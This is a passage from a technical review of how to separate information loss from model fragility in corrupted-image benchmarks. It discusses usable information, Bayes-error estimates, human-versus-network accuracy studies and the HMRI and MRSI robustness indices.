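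They therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules, such as all networks of a certain design. For input $X$ and answer $Y$, let $f[X](Y)$ be the probability that rule $f$ assigns to the true answer, and let $\varnothing$ stand for no input. Then

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

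The first quantity is the uncertainty that remains under the best rule in the set. The second, called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is how much the input reduces that uncertainty. If the set includes every possible rule, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

If a yes-or-no question has two equally common answers, the best rule without the image gives each a probability of 50%, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the best rule for blurred images gives the true answer a probability of 60% on every image, the usable information is 0.26 bits. If restoration raises this probability to 90%, the usable information becomes 0.85 bits. The restored image can't contain more information than the blurred one, so the blurred one must already have contained at least 0.85 bits, most of which the networks could not extract. Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable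 information but never mutual information.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single items, which can be negative when a model would do better to ignore its input. On a corruption benchmark, a negative value would identify images that mislead a model rather than just leave it uncertain.

$\mathcal{V}$-information assumes the best rule in the set for the images in question, so a network trained only on clean photographs may use less of the information in a blurred image than it would after training on blurred images. Li and colleagues were closing this gap when they retrained a large vision model on their distorted images. Fragility can come from this gap or from limits on what the model's design can learn.

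### Success proves more than failure

If one system scores 75% on corrupted images, the best achievable accuracy is at least 75%, apart from sampling error, even if a hundred other systems score 40%. But if every available system scores 40%, the best achievable accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, because a better system may still be developed. For instance, networks trained on a particular corruption can outperform people on it.

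The success has to be reliable, and it has to come from the image. One correct answer to a four-option question proves very little, because it may be a lucky guess. Random guessing would get at least 15 of 20 such questions right only about four times in a million. But a model could also beat chance by guessing answers from the question or memorizing them from the test set, so the researcher still has to rule out both.

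Proving that an answer is gone from the pixels requires an argument about the corruption itself. If corrupting photographs of two different bus numbers produces exactly the same pixels, no system can tell from those pixels which number was in the original photograph. This proves that the answer is gone for that pair of images, but corruption benchmarks rarely include such proofs.

Results from real systems therefore give only an upper bound on information loss. In the example above, the best achievable accuracy on clean images was 98%. If the best system tested scores 65% on the corrupted images, information loss is at most 33 points. The true loss in that example was 28 points, and a stronger system would bring the estimate closer to it.

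### Estimating the best achievable accuracy

The ideal classifier's probabilities are unknown for real photographs, so researchers have tried to estimate its error from how much people disagree. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) use soft labels, which give the share of people choosing each answer, in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* If 45 of 50 people say a picture shows an animal and 5 say a vehicle, the estimated error for that picture is 10%. The estimate for the whole test is the average over all pictures.

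Ishida and colleagues applied the method to the CIFAR-10 test set, for which about 50 people had labeled each image. They split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways. Each time, a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum. They suspected that the network had overfitted to the test images, but its error rate on a new test set of the same kind was still below the estimate.

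The explanation from Ishida and colleagues describes what is in effect a corruption experiment. The makers of CIFAR-10 found images by searching for the class names, then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. The people who supplied the soft labels saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes, which made them less certain. The network recovered the original labels from the same small images, so downscaling had made the images harder for people without removing the answers. The estimate therefore included uncertainty that came from the people rather than the pixels.

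In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) correct such estimates with the original labels. They rank the images by people's soft labels, then adjust the percentages to fit how often the original label was "animal", keeping the ranking the same. On CIFAR-10 this gave a far more plausible estimate than the uncorrected labels. A corruption benchmark's inherited labels could serve the same purpose, because each gives the true answer for one corrupted image.

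But the guarantee for Ushio and colleagues' method requires people to have ranked the images in the right order of probability, and that fails if a network can distinguish pictures that look equally confusing to people. Matching percentages to frequencies isn't enough. If half the images are animals and half vehicles, giving every picture a 50% chance of being an animal matches the overall frequency but implies an unavoidable error of 50%, even if every picture is unmistakable. The method is also limited to questions with two possible answers.

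Another approach estimates the limit from many models. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes Snoopy, a system that extracts image features with a collection of pretrained networks. For each network, it gives every test image the label of the training image with the most similar features. With unlimited data, the error rate of this nearest-neighbour method sets upper and lower limits on the Bayes error. An error rate of 10% with ten classes, for example, would put the Bayes error between about 5% and 10%. Snoopy computes the lower limit for each network and keeps the smallest.

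With a finite training set, these limits are only approximate. Each network's features are also computed from the image, so they may lack information that the pixels still contain. This is a particular risk with corrupted images, because networks trained mostly on clean photographs may discard the weak signal that remains. If every network in the collection does so, this shared weakness will look like information missing from the images. Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy on wrong labels and left noisy or incomplete inputs to future work.

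Theisen and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown probabilities by generating artificial images from a model whose probabilities they can calculate. This gives the exact Bayes error, but for a distribution that only approximates real photographs. Memory requirements also restricted them to images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their result requires the transformation to be invertible, so it doesn't directly apply to images that have been downscaled and rounded.

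### When the tested model sets the threshold

In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) try to determine why a vision-language model gives a wrong answer. They test four models on questions that require recognizing something in a picture and then recalling a fact about it, such as where an insect is native to. One of their error categories, "visual-evidence failure", covers cases where the image has become too poor.

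To create these cases, Vo and colleagues start with pictures for which the model answers yes when asked whether the picture shows, for example, a pale tussock moth, and no when asked about three other names of the same kind. They then degrade each picture in up to four steps, each combining blur, noise, JPEG compression and downscaling. The mildest level uses a blur with a standard deviation of 2.5 and shrinks the image to 75% of its size before enlarging it again; the strongest uses 5.5 and 40%. After each step, they repeat the question with the correct name. They apply the label "visual-evidence failure" to the first version for which the model no longer answers yes.

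That threshold marks where the model stops recognizing the moth, which can happen because the blur has removed the moth's features or because the model handles blur poorly. If one model fails at the first level and another still recognizes the moth reliably at the third, the first-level picture must contain enough evidence to identify it. Yet the procedure labels that picture a visual-evidence failure for the first model. Vo and colleagues run the tests separately for each model and point out that the same item can get different labels, but a given picture contains the same information for all four models.

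Using these labels to correct a robustness score would favor fragile models. The less corruption it takes to make a model fail, the more of its failures the correction would attribute to the images and not count against the model. A model that failed at the slightest noise would be scored as having no fragility.

The check after each step is also weaker than the first one because it tests only the correct name. A model that tends to answer "yes" can pass without recognizing anything. The check can also fail a model that is more likely to answer "no" when the image is poor, even if that model would still choose the right name from a list.

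The repair experiment by Vo and colleagues suggests that the degraded pictures still contained some of the evidence. When a classifier predicted a visual-evidence failure, GPT-5 received the degraded picture and an instruction to make it clearer. The original model then answered the question again using the repaired picture. These repairs contributed to the overall gain in accuracy. GPT-5 saw neither the question nor the original picture, so by the data processing inequality the repaired picture could not contain more information about the answer than the degraded one.

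A simple classifier trained on the models' internal image representations separated visual-evidence failures from failures on entities the model had never recognized, with an average score of 97.0, compared with 31.4 for random ranking. But the visual-evidence failures involve degraded images and the others involve clear ones, so the classifier may just be detecting the degradation.

Vo and colleagues describe their categories as operational and specific to each model, not as the true causes of errors. That is reasonable for deciding whether to try repairing a picture, because a repair can help in either case. Separating information loss from fragility requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the model under test. Counting the evidence as missing only when all four models fail would be an improvement, although a fifth model might still recognize the moth.

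## How accurate are people on corrupted images, and is their accuracy an upper limit?

A threshold that doesn't depend on the model under test has to come from another observer, and people are the obvious choice. Dodge and Karam (2017) use people as that observer in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*. They reason that any observer should lose some accuracy on distorted images, because distortion removes information. If people and neural networks do about equally badly, the images may be "inherently difficult to recognize". If people do better, human vision has an ability that the networks lack. Later experiments support only the second inference, because networks can also do better than people.

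### Dog breeds under blur and noise

Dodge and Karam used photographs of ten dog breeds from ImageNet, choosing similar classes to make the task hard. They blurred half of the 200 test photographs and added random noise to the other half, at five levels each. Fifteen people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants first looked through 25 clean photographs of each breed and could see these again during the test. They had no "don't know" option, because a network always gives an answer.

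On clean photographs, people identified 92.9% of the dogs on average, about as many as the three networks in the study. (Dodge and Karam discarded the results of one participant who scored 8%.) On blurred and noisy photographs, people were far more accurate than the networks. Fine-tuning the networks on blurred or noisy copies narrowed the gap, but they remained much less accurate than people. Blur lowered human accuracy faster than noise did, while the networks showed the opposite pattern. Information loss alone can't explain both patterns, since people and networks were tested on the same images.

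The size of the gap is less certain. To stop people from remembering a clearer version of an image, Dodge and Karam showed the most distorted version first and moved to a milder one only after a wrong answer. A correct answer counted for all the milder versions too, so someone guessing at random would get credit for 10% of the images at the strongest level and 41% at the mildest. The networks went through the same procedure, but without fine-tuning they assigned most of the heavily distorted images to one or two breeds. A network that repeats the same wrong breed at every level doesn't benefit from the extra attempts.

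### Twelve kinds of degradation

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, made a much larger comparison, with 82,880 human trials in a laboratory. They degraded photographs in twelve ways:

- removing the colour, or replacing each colour with its opposite;
- lowering the contrast;
- adding uniform noise, a random amount of brightness in every pixel;
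- low-pass filtering, which blurs the image, and high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail;
- two changes to the wave patterns that make up an image, called phase noise and power equalisation;
- rotating the image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees;
- three versions of a distortion called an eidolon, which scrambles the image's structure.

In each trial, the image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupted further visual processing. The participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car or chair. Geirhos and colleagues kept the display short to limit feedback between brain areas, because the three networks they tested (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) process an image in a single forward pass. Each experiment had three to six participants, none of whom saw the same image twice during it.

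People and networks did about equally well on images whose colours had been removed or reversed. People had a small advantage under low contrast, phase noise and power equalisation, and a larger one under the other seven degradations. One of those seven was rotation, which is invertible, so the networks' extra errors on rotated images are due to fragility.

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, gives exact accuracies for uniform noise. The photographs were grey and had 30% of their normal contrast. At a noise width of 0.1, each pixel became lighter or darker by up to a tenth of the range from black to white.

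| Observer | No noise | Noise width 0.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

The human score limits how much of VGG-16's drop could be due to information loss. People scored 75.1% on the noisy images, so the best achievable accuracy on them is at least that high. Without noise, the best achievable accuracy is at most 100%, which means the noise lowered it by at most 24.9 points. VGG-16 lost 45.9 points, so at least 21 of those points are due to fragility.

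People's and networks' mistakes also became less alike as the noise increased. All 16 categories appeared equally often, and people kept using all of them in their answers, while the networks increasingly gave the same few. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of the images and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%. People still identified 45.6% of the images at that level, so the images contained information that the networks didn't use.

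Geirhos and colleagues then compared people and networks at equal accuracy by giving people noisier images. Both confused much the same categories when accuracy was high, but their confusions differed substantially at lower accuracy. Two observers with the same accuracy can therefore fail for different reasons, so equal failure is weaker evidence that the images are inherently difficult.

### Networks that do better than people

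In the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on degraded images. Each network trained on one kind of degradation was far more accurate than people on that kind. The images therefore contained more information about their categories than people extracted when they saw each image for 200 milliseconds. Treating human accuracy as the upper limit would count avoidable errors as information loss.

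Dodge and Karam found that fine-tuned networks were still less accurate than people, but they set aside only 250 photographs for training. Geirhos and colleagues trained on about a fifth of ImageNet, more than 200,000 photographs. Dodge and Karam's small training set probably explains at least part of the human advantage they found.

The specialised networks generalised badly. One trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on every degradation in this experiment except one of these two kinds of noise. These networks got only 11% to 14% of images right on the noise they had not seen, where guessing gives 6.25%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%, which Geirhos and colleagues describe as a lower bound on the achievable performance.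 So fragility accounted for at least 56 percentage points of the other networks' shortfall. A specialised network can show what information an image still contains, even though the network itself is not robust.

The same pattern appears in LAION-C, Li and colleagues' benchmark of six artificial distortions. Nineteen students classified its images in a laboratory. The table compares the students with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, and with the large vision model that Li and colleagues retrained on the distortions.

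| Distortion | Average person | Best person | GPT-4o | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 42.8% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 45.4% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 65.1% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 80.1% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 54.2% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 36.5% | 67.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 54.1% | 87.7% |

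Even where people are the most accurate observers available, their accuracy may be far below the upper limit. At the strongest setting of the vertical-lines distortion, the best person outperformed every model that had not trained on it, but a model retrained on this distortion classified 90.0% of those images correctly.

Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained model uses cues that people would not, and that models in general use the background. For example, a patch of water could suggest a fish that the stickers have almost entirely covered. If such guesses don't count as recognizing the object, the retrained model's accuracy overstates how much information about the object remains in the image.

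### Seventeen datasets and 52 models

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 datasets. Twelve datasets used the degradations from the first comparison, and the others included sketches, silhouettes and photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. Two models had higher average accuracy than people. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, scored 82.9%, and a large vision transformer, trained on 14 million images, scored 73.3%.

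The average hides large differences between datasets. Models were more accurate than people on 12 of them, including uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. People were more accurate on the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and low-pass filtering. A later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023), reports that none of the 52 models comes close to human robustness on low-pass filtered images. These blurred images must therefore have contained information that all the models failed to use. People likewise failed to use some of the information in the noisy images, so neither human nor model accuracy can serve as the upper limit for every corruption.

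People and models also tend to fail on different images. Error consistency measures how much more often two observers are right or wrong on the same images than would be expected by chance, given their accuracies. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, consistency between people and even the best models was only about half that between two people. A model may therefore be able to classify an image that people get wrong, even where their overall scores are similar.

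### Conditions in which people do poorly

The benchmark scores of Geirhos and colleagues omit every condition (one degradation at one strength) in which people averaged less than 20% correct. The omitted conditions include the two strongest levels of uniform noise, the two strongest blurs, and contrasts of 3% and 1%. The rule removes 20 of the 61 degraded conditions in the twelve datasets based on the earlier study. Geirhos and colleagues explain that comparing models with human errors is futile when people are guessing.

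That is a good reason to omit these conditions when comparing patterns of error, but it doesn't show that the images had become unrecognisable. Xu, Dickens and colleagues reanalysed the same human data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) and found that people scored significantly above chance in 54 of 65 conditions and at chance in the other 11. So about nine of the 20 omitted conditions still contained information that people could use.

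Xu, Dickens and colleagues sort the conditions into four groups by how far they lower human accuracy. People perform at chance in the most extreme group, which Xu and colleagues take to suggest "little or no recognisable information". That is a fair description for people who see an image for a fifth of a second, but a model can sometimes do better. In the 2017 experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people were at chance on images with 1% of their normal contrast, while VGG-16, with no special training on low contrast, classified 17.5% correctly, nearly three times the chance rate. An answerability rule based on human accuracy would have discarded these images.

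### Recent comparisons with vision-language models

Vision-language models do better than people on some distortions and worse on others. In Li and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o scored nearly 17 points higher than the best person on the luminance checkerboard and 15 points lower on mosaics. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another model from 2024, averaged 50.2%, above the average person but below the best.

Some other images are easy for people and difficult for these models. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) tested people and vision-language models on distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words. People could still read the text, but the models failed systematically. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) found that three models named ordinary letters and shapes as well as people did, but were considerably less accurate when the same letters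 or shapes overlapped. In both studies, people could find the answer in the image, so the models' additional errors were due to fragility. Newer models may no longer make these errors, which would also be evidence that the images contained enough information.

### What raises or lowers a human score

People's measured accuracy depends on the test conditions, and viewing time is one of the largest differences between these experiments. Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for 0.2 seconds, and Li and colleagues for 2.5 seconds. Dodge and Karam's online participants spent a median of six seconds on each clean validation image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better with more time.

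The short display suited their purpose of comparing networks with the first, rapid stage of human vision, but it is less suitable for estimating what an image contains. In the 2017 experiment, the photographs without noise had lost only their colour and some contrast. People identified 80.5% of them, while VGG-16 classified 89.9% correctly. If the human score were an upper limit, almost a fifth of these photographs would count as unanswerable.

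Human accuracy also depends on the number and kind of answer options. With 16 everyday categories, a participant only has to recognise a dog, and a dog's outline can stay visible under a blur that hides the markings of its breed. A human score on this task can't serve as the ceiling for ImageNet-C, where a model has to choose among 1,000 classes that include more than a hundred dog breeds. If people were tested on all 1,000 classes, their errors would partly reflect memory and fatigue, because many people don't know the breeds, and Dodge and Karam note that human tests on ImageNet take about a minute per image.

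In the 2018 study, the specialised networks had the advantage of more practice than people. They made 100 passes through training images with degradations of the same kind and strength as in the test, while people had about ten minutes of practice. Li and colleagues used different distortions in the warm-up so that participants could not adapt to the ones in the test. Their results therefore allow a fair comparison with a model that has never seen the test distortions, but don't show how well people could do after weeks of training on them.

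The order of the images can also lower human scores. Geirhos and colleagues mixed all noise levels at random, and they point out that people would probably have done better if each level had been shown in a separate block. Separate blocks would not help a network that classifies each image independently.

Online experiments can recruit many people easily, but the researcher can't control their screens, viewing distance or attention. Geirhos and colleagues therefore preferred to test a few people in a darkened laboratory with a calibrated monitor, and in the later study they also tested each person's eyesight. Calibration is particularly important at low contrast, where a poor screen could remove the remaining differences in brightness. Part of the accuracy loss in the original contrast experiment came from JPEG compression rather than lower contrast. Three people who repeated the experiment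 with losslessly stored images scored 2.68 points higher on average than with JPEG files.

### Average person, best person or majority vote

Researchers also have to decide how to combine the results of several people. On LAION-C, Li and colleagues report 47.0% accuracy for the average person and 55.2% for the best. GPT-4o, at 54.1%, is clearly better than the average person and slightly worse than the best.

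The 55.2% averages the top scores of different people, because each person saw only two of the six distortions. About six people saw each distortion, with 300 images each. Even if all six were equally good, the highest score would be roughly three points above their average by chance. A researcher would have to test the best observer again on new images to measure that person's true accuracy.

A majority vote can be more accurate than the people who take part in it, because their mistakes partly cancel out. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) asked three people with imaging experience to name the type and severity of a distortion, choosing from four options. Their average accuracy was 60.2%, while the majority vote was right 65.7% of the time. The best of 18 vision-language models scored 61.9%, above the average person but below the vote. However, the vote covered only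 256 images, and its 95% confidence interval of 59.4% to 71.5% includes the model's score. Naming a distortion is a different task from recognising what the image shows, so these figures can't be used as an upper limit for object recognition, but any comparison with people involves the same choice between average accuracy and the majority vote.

Average human accuracy is appropriate for comparing a model with a typical person. The accuracy of a majority vote, or of the best observer when retested, is better for estimating how much information an image contains, because the aim is to find the highest accuracy anyone can reliably achieve.

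### Which conclusions a human score supports

When people reliably outperform a model at the same task on the same corrupted images, the model is fragile. Giving people little viewing time or practice doesn't undermine this conclusion, because better conditions would probably have widened the gap. But the researcher has to rule out anything that inflates the human score, such as using the luckiest participant's score or giving credit for repeated guesses.

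When people and a model do equally badly, the result doesn't show whether the information is missing. On LAION-C, GPT-4o and the best observers both got about 45% of the images wrong. The retrained model got only 12.3% wrong, so information loss can account for at most about 12 of those 45 points, even though, by the first half of Dodge and Karam's argument, the distortions might have made those images inherently difficult. Even when people perform at chance, proving that the information is gone requires an argument about the corruption itself.

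Human accuracy can still be a useful standard when a system takes over a task from people, such as watching a road through fog. A researcher who wants to estimate information loss should instead use, for each corruption, the highest accuracy that any person, group or trained model has achieved on new images. On LAION-C, the retrained model had the highest accuracy on five of the six distortions. Another vision transformer that Li and colleagues tested had the highest on the luminance checkerboard, at 98.6%. In the 2021 comparison, people had the highest accuracy on low-pass filtered images.

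## How does a score measured against human accuracy work?

Human accuracy can serve as a minimum standard, though it isn't an upper limit. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) made this a requirement for the vision components of safety-critical products such as self-driving cars. If a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the component's either. A later study from largely the same group extended the comparison to every level of corruption and summarised it in two indices.

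### The range that people tolerate

To check the requirement, we need to know how much corruption people tolerate. A corruption's settings are a poor scale for this because the same increase in brightness can make objects in a dark photograph easier to see but wash out a photograph that is already bright. Hu and colleagues therefore use a scale they call visual change, which runs from 0, for an image that looks no worse than the original, to 1, for an image that has lost all its visual information.

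About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the main experiment, they saw ImageNet photographs for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each showed a car. For each of eight corruptions, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 corrupted images and collected five judgments of each, plus five of each original. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues then sorted the judgments by visual change and smoothed the results. The tolerated range ends where a statistical test found that human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals.

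| Corruption | Visual change at which the tolerated range ends |
|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 |

These limits apply only to similar images and the same task. On the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, which look blurry even before corruption, the range for JPEG compression ended at 0.60 instead of 0.94. An experiment with fewer judgments also gives a wider tolerated range, because a drop in accuracy has to be larger to count as significant.

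Within the tolerated range, a component must be at least as accurate on corrupted images as on the originals. In a second version of the requirement, it must keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, so no labels are needed. Because the component is compared only with itself, a poor classifier can pass if corruption doesn't make it worse. The requirement therefore tests only for fragility, on images where people do as well as on the originals. It doesn't cover images beyond that range, including those that many people can still recognise.

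None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirement with 95% confidence, but the shortfalls on ImageNet were tiny. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's accuracy at spotting cars fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop smaller than its reported uncertainty of 0.61 points. The test is also strict, because a model passes only if there is 95% confidence that its accuracy did not drop at all. A model that did exactly as well on noisy images as on clean ones would fail about 95% of the time. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence of fragility. One model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under changes in contrast that people tolerated.

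### How visual change is calculated

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, replace the pass-or-fail requirement with a score over the whole range from 0 to 1. They calculate visual change from Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an established measure of image quality:

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\; 1-\text{VIF})$$

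VIF estimates how much information a viewer can extract from the corrupted image, as a fraction of what the same viewer can extract from the original. It splits the image into layers, from coarse shapes to fine detail. It models the corruption as weakening each layer and adding noise to it, and the viewer's eyes and brain as a further source of noise. Some changes, such as a moderate increase in contrast, can improve an image and push VIF above 1, in which case the visual change is 0.

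In a simplified example with one layer, the layer's signal has 15 times the variance of the viewer's own noise. The standard formula for a noisy channel, $\tfrac12\log_2(1+\text{signal}/\text{noise})$, gives 2 bits for each value in the original. A corruption then adds noise with four times the variance of the viewer's own, which lowers the signal-to-noise ratio from 15 to 3 and leaves 1 bit. VIF is therefore 0.5, and so is the visual change. Fading the layer to about 45% of its original contrast, with no added noise, also lowers the ratio to 3, so a grainy picture and a faint one can have the same visual change.

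### From sampled images to a curve

To test a model on one corruption, Shen and colleagues pick an image at random, pick a setting at random from everything the corruption allows, and calculate the visual change of the result. They repeat this until they have 50,000 corrupted images, sort them into 40 equal intervals of visual change, and work out the model's accuracy in each interval. They then fit a smooth curve that can only fall as visual change increases and that starts at the model's clean accuracy. The score is the area under this curve:

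$$A = \int_0^1 s(v)\,dv$$

Here $s(v)$ is the accuracy at visual change $v$. Because the scale is one unit long, the area under the curve is also the average accuracy over the range. The curve is more certain in intervals with more images, but those intervals don't get extra weight. The average on ImageNet-C, by contrast, depends on which five severities the designers chose.

The score gives every part of the range equal weight. Shen and colleagues point out that a user could choose other weights, for example to emphasise heavy snow for a system that will work in the Arctic.

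The human curve comes from 7,718 people on Mechanical Turk who passed a qualification test and attention checks. The procedure followed that of Geirhos and colleagues, with each image shown for 200 milliseconds and sorted into one of 16 everyday categories. Shen and colleagues mapped the models' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories. The participants made about 70,000 judgments of corrupted images and 50,000 of originals. Nine of the 14 corruptions come from ImageNet-C, four come from a software library for altering images, and the last is uniform noise.

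The 70,000 judgments average about 5,000 per corruption, or 125 per interval if spread evenly across the 40 intervals. At an accuracy of 80%, 125 independent judgments give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Smoothing reduces this error, but small differences between a model's curve and the human curve still need cautious interpretation.

### HMRI and MRSI

The two indices compare the model's curve $s_m$ with the human curve $s_h$. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how far the model matches people, and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures how far it exceeds them. Let $A_h$ and $A_m$ be the areas under the two curves. Then

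$$\text{HMRI} = 1-\frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\,s_h-s_m)\,dv}{A_h} \qquad\quad \text{MRSI} = \frac{\int_0^1 \max(0,\,s_m-s_h)\,dv}{A_m}$$

The first integral adds up people's lead in accuracy over the model, across the levels of visual change where people are ahead. The second does the same for the model's lead over people, where the model is ahead. An HMRI of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every level of visual change, and an MRSI of 0 means it is never more accurate than they are.

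Suppose people score 0.9 up to a visual change of 0.8 and 0.3 beyond it, while a model scores 0.7 and 0.4.

| | Visual change 0 to 0.8 | Visual change 0.8 to 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| Model's accuracy | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| People's lead | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Model's lead | 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

HMRI is 1 − 0.16/0.78 = 0.795, and MRSI is 0.02/0.64 = 0.031. Dividing the model's area by the human area would give a higher score, 0.82, because the model's good results on the worst images would offset some of its failures on images that people recognise easily.

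### Images that nobody can read

The plain area has the same weakness as mPC. If nobody can recognise anything beyond a visual change of 0.8, even a perfect model can only guess there, and its area is about 0.81 instead of 1. HMRI avoids this because people are no more accurate than the model on images that they can't recognise either.

In the next table, people score 0.9 and a model scores 0.7 on readable images. On the rest, both score 1/16, the chance rate with 16 categories. The error ratio is the model's error divided by people's error, which would be the corruption error if people were the reference.

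| Unreadable part of the range | Model's area | Error ratio | HMRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.778 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 1.60 | 0.782 |
| 40% | 0.45 | 1.28 | 0.788 |

The model is equally good on readable images in all three rows, but its area falls by a third and the error ratio moves towards 1, as mCE does when a test contains unanswerable items. HMRI rises by only 0.01, because guesses that the model and humans both get right count as agreement. Guessing would have a larger effect in a task with two options.

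HMRI undercounts model failures when people fail on images that still contain enough information to classify them. A model that fails on the same images isn't penalized, even if another network can classify them. A model with an HMRI of 1 therefore does as well as the people in the experiment but may still be fragile. HMRI would count more of these failures if the reference at each corruption level were human accuracy or the best model's accuracy, whichever is higher.

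HMRI also doesn't separate fragility from low clean accuracy. In the worked example, the model is already 20 points behind people on uncorrupted images, and the gap never grows. People's whole lead could therefore come from the model's weaker recognition of clean photographs. To judge fragility in the sense of how much accuracy drops under corruption, a reader needs the clean accuracy of both people and the model as well as the index.

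### What the study found

Shen and colleagues tested 21 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, which matches images with text. Under Gaussian noise, none reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy. The best three, among them DINOv2, were more accurate than people once visual change passed 0.85. The other models' failures beyond that point therefore can't all be due to information loss.

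The results for uniform noise show why one index is not enough. The larger of two transformers that differ mainly in size had the higher HMRI, but the smaller had the higher MRSI. The larger model's accuracy was closer to human accuracy up to a visual change of 0.8, then dropped well below the smaller model's.

The gap between people and models was largest for blur. For ResNet-50, Shen and colleagues report figures before and after fine-tuning on about 12,000 training images that covered the range of visual change. The human areas in this table are calculated from the published indices, since $A_h \times \text{HMRI}$ and $A_m \times (1-\text{MRSI})$ both equal the area that lies under both curves.

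| Corruption | People's area | ResNet-50's area | After fine-tuning | HMRI | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Glass blur | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Frost | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

Averaged over all levels of glass blur, ResNet-50 was wrong about 53% of the time and people about 18%. Missing information can therefore explain at most about 18 of the model's 53 points of error. Fine-tuning cut the model's error by 18 points, all of which must have been avoidable, but the remaining error rate of about 35% was still well above the human rate.

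The finding that no model matched people applies to models from 2023 and earlier. Li and colleagues later found models that matched or beat the best people on artificial distortions. Those distortions did not include ordinary blur, where Shen and colleagues found the largest gap, so the comparison doesn't show whether newer models have closed it.

Human experiments are expensive, so Shen and colleagues looked for ways to reuse their results. The human curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable from one another, as were those for five kinds of blur. They suggest showing people pairs of images and asking whether both have the same corruption. If people can't tell the two corruptions apart, a researcher can use one human curve for both. Shen and colleagues estimate that this check takes about 5 minutes, compared with about 5.5 hours for a full experiment.

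Using a shared human curve is a reasonable shortcut for estimating human accuracy, but it doesn't measure the information in the images. Most models came closer to human accuracy under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, although people did equally well on both. The shared curve can't show whether this is because the models are more fragile under Gaussian noise or because uniform noise leaves more information that only a network can use.

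### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues also measured the visual change of the images in ImageNet-C. They counted an interval of visual change as covered if it held at least 20 images. For the nine corruptions that the two test sets share, ImageNet-C covered between 33% of the range (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness), while their own test sets covered between 59% and 100%. Coverage in their sets was lowest for shot noise and impulse noise, whose strength rises so steeply with the setting that random sampling rarely produces mild examples. For these two corruptions, the fitted curve has to fill in the range between the clean score and the stronger examples with little data.

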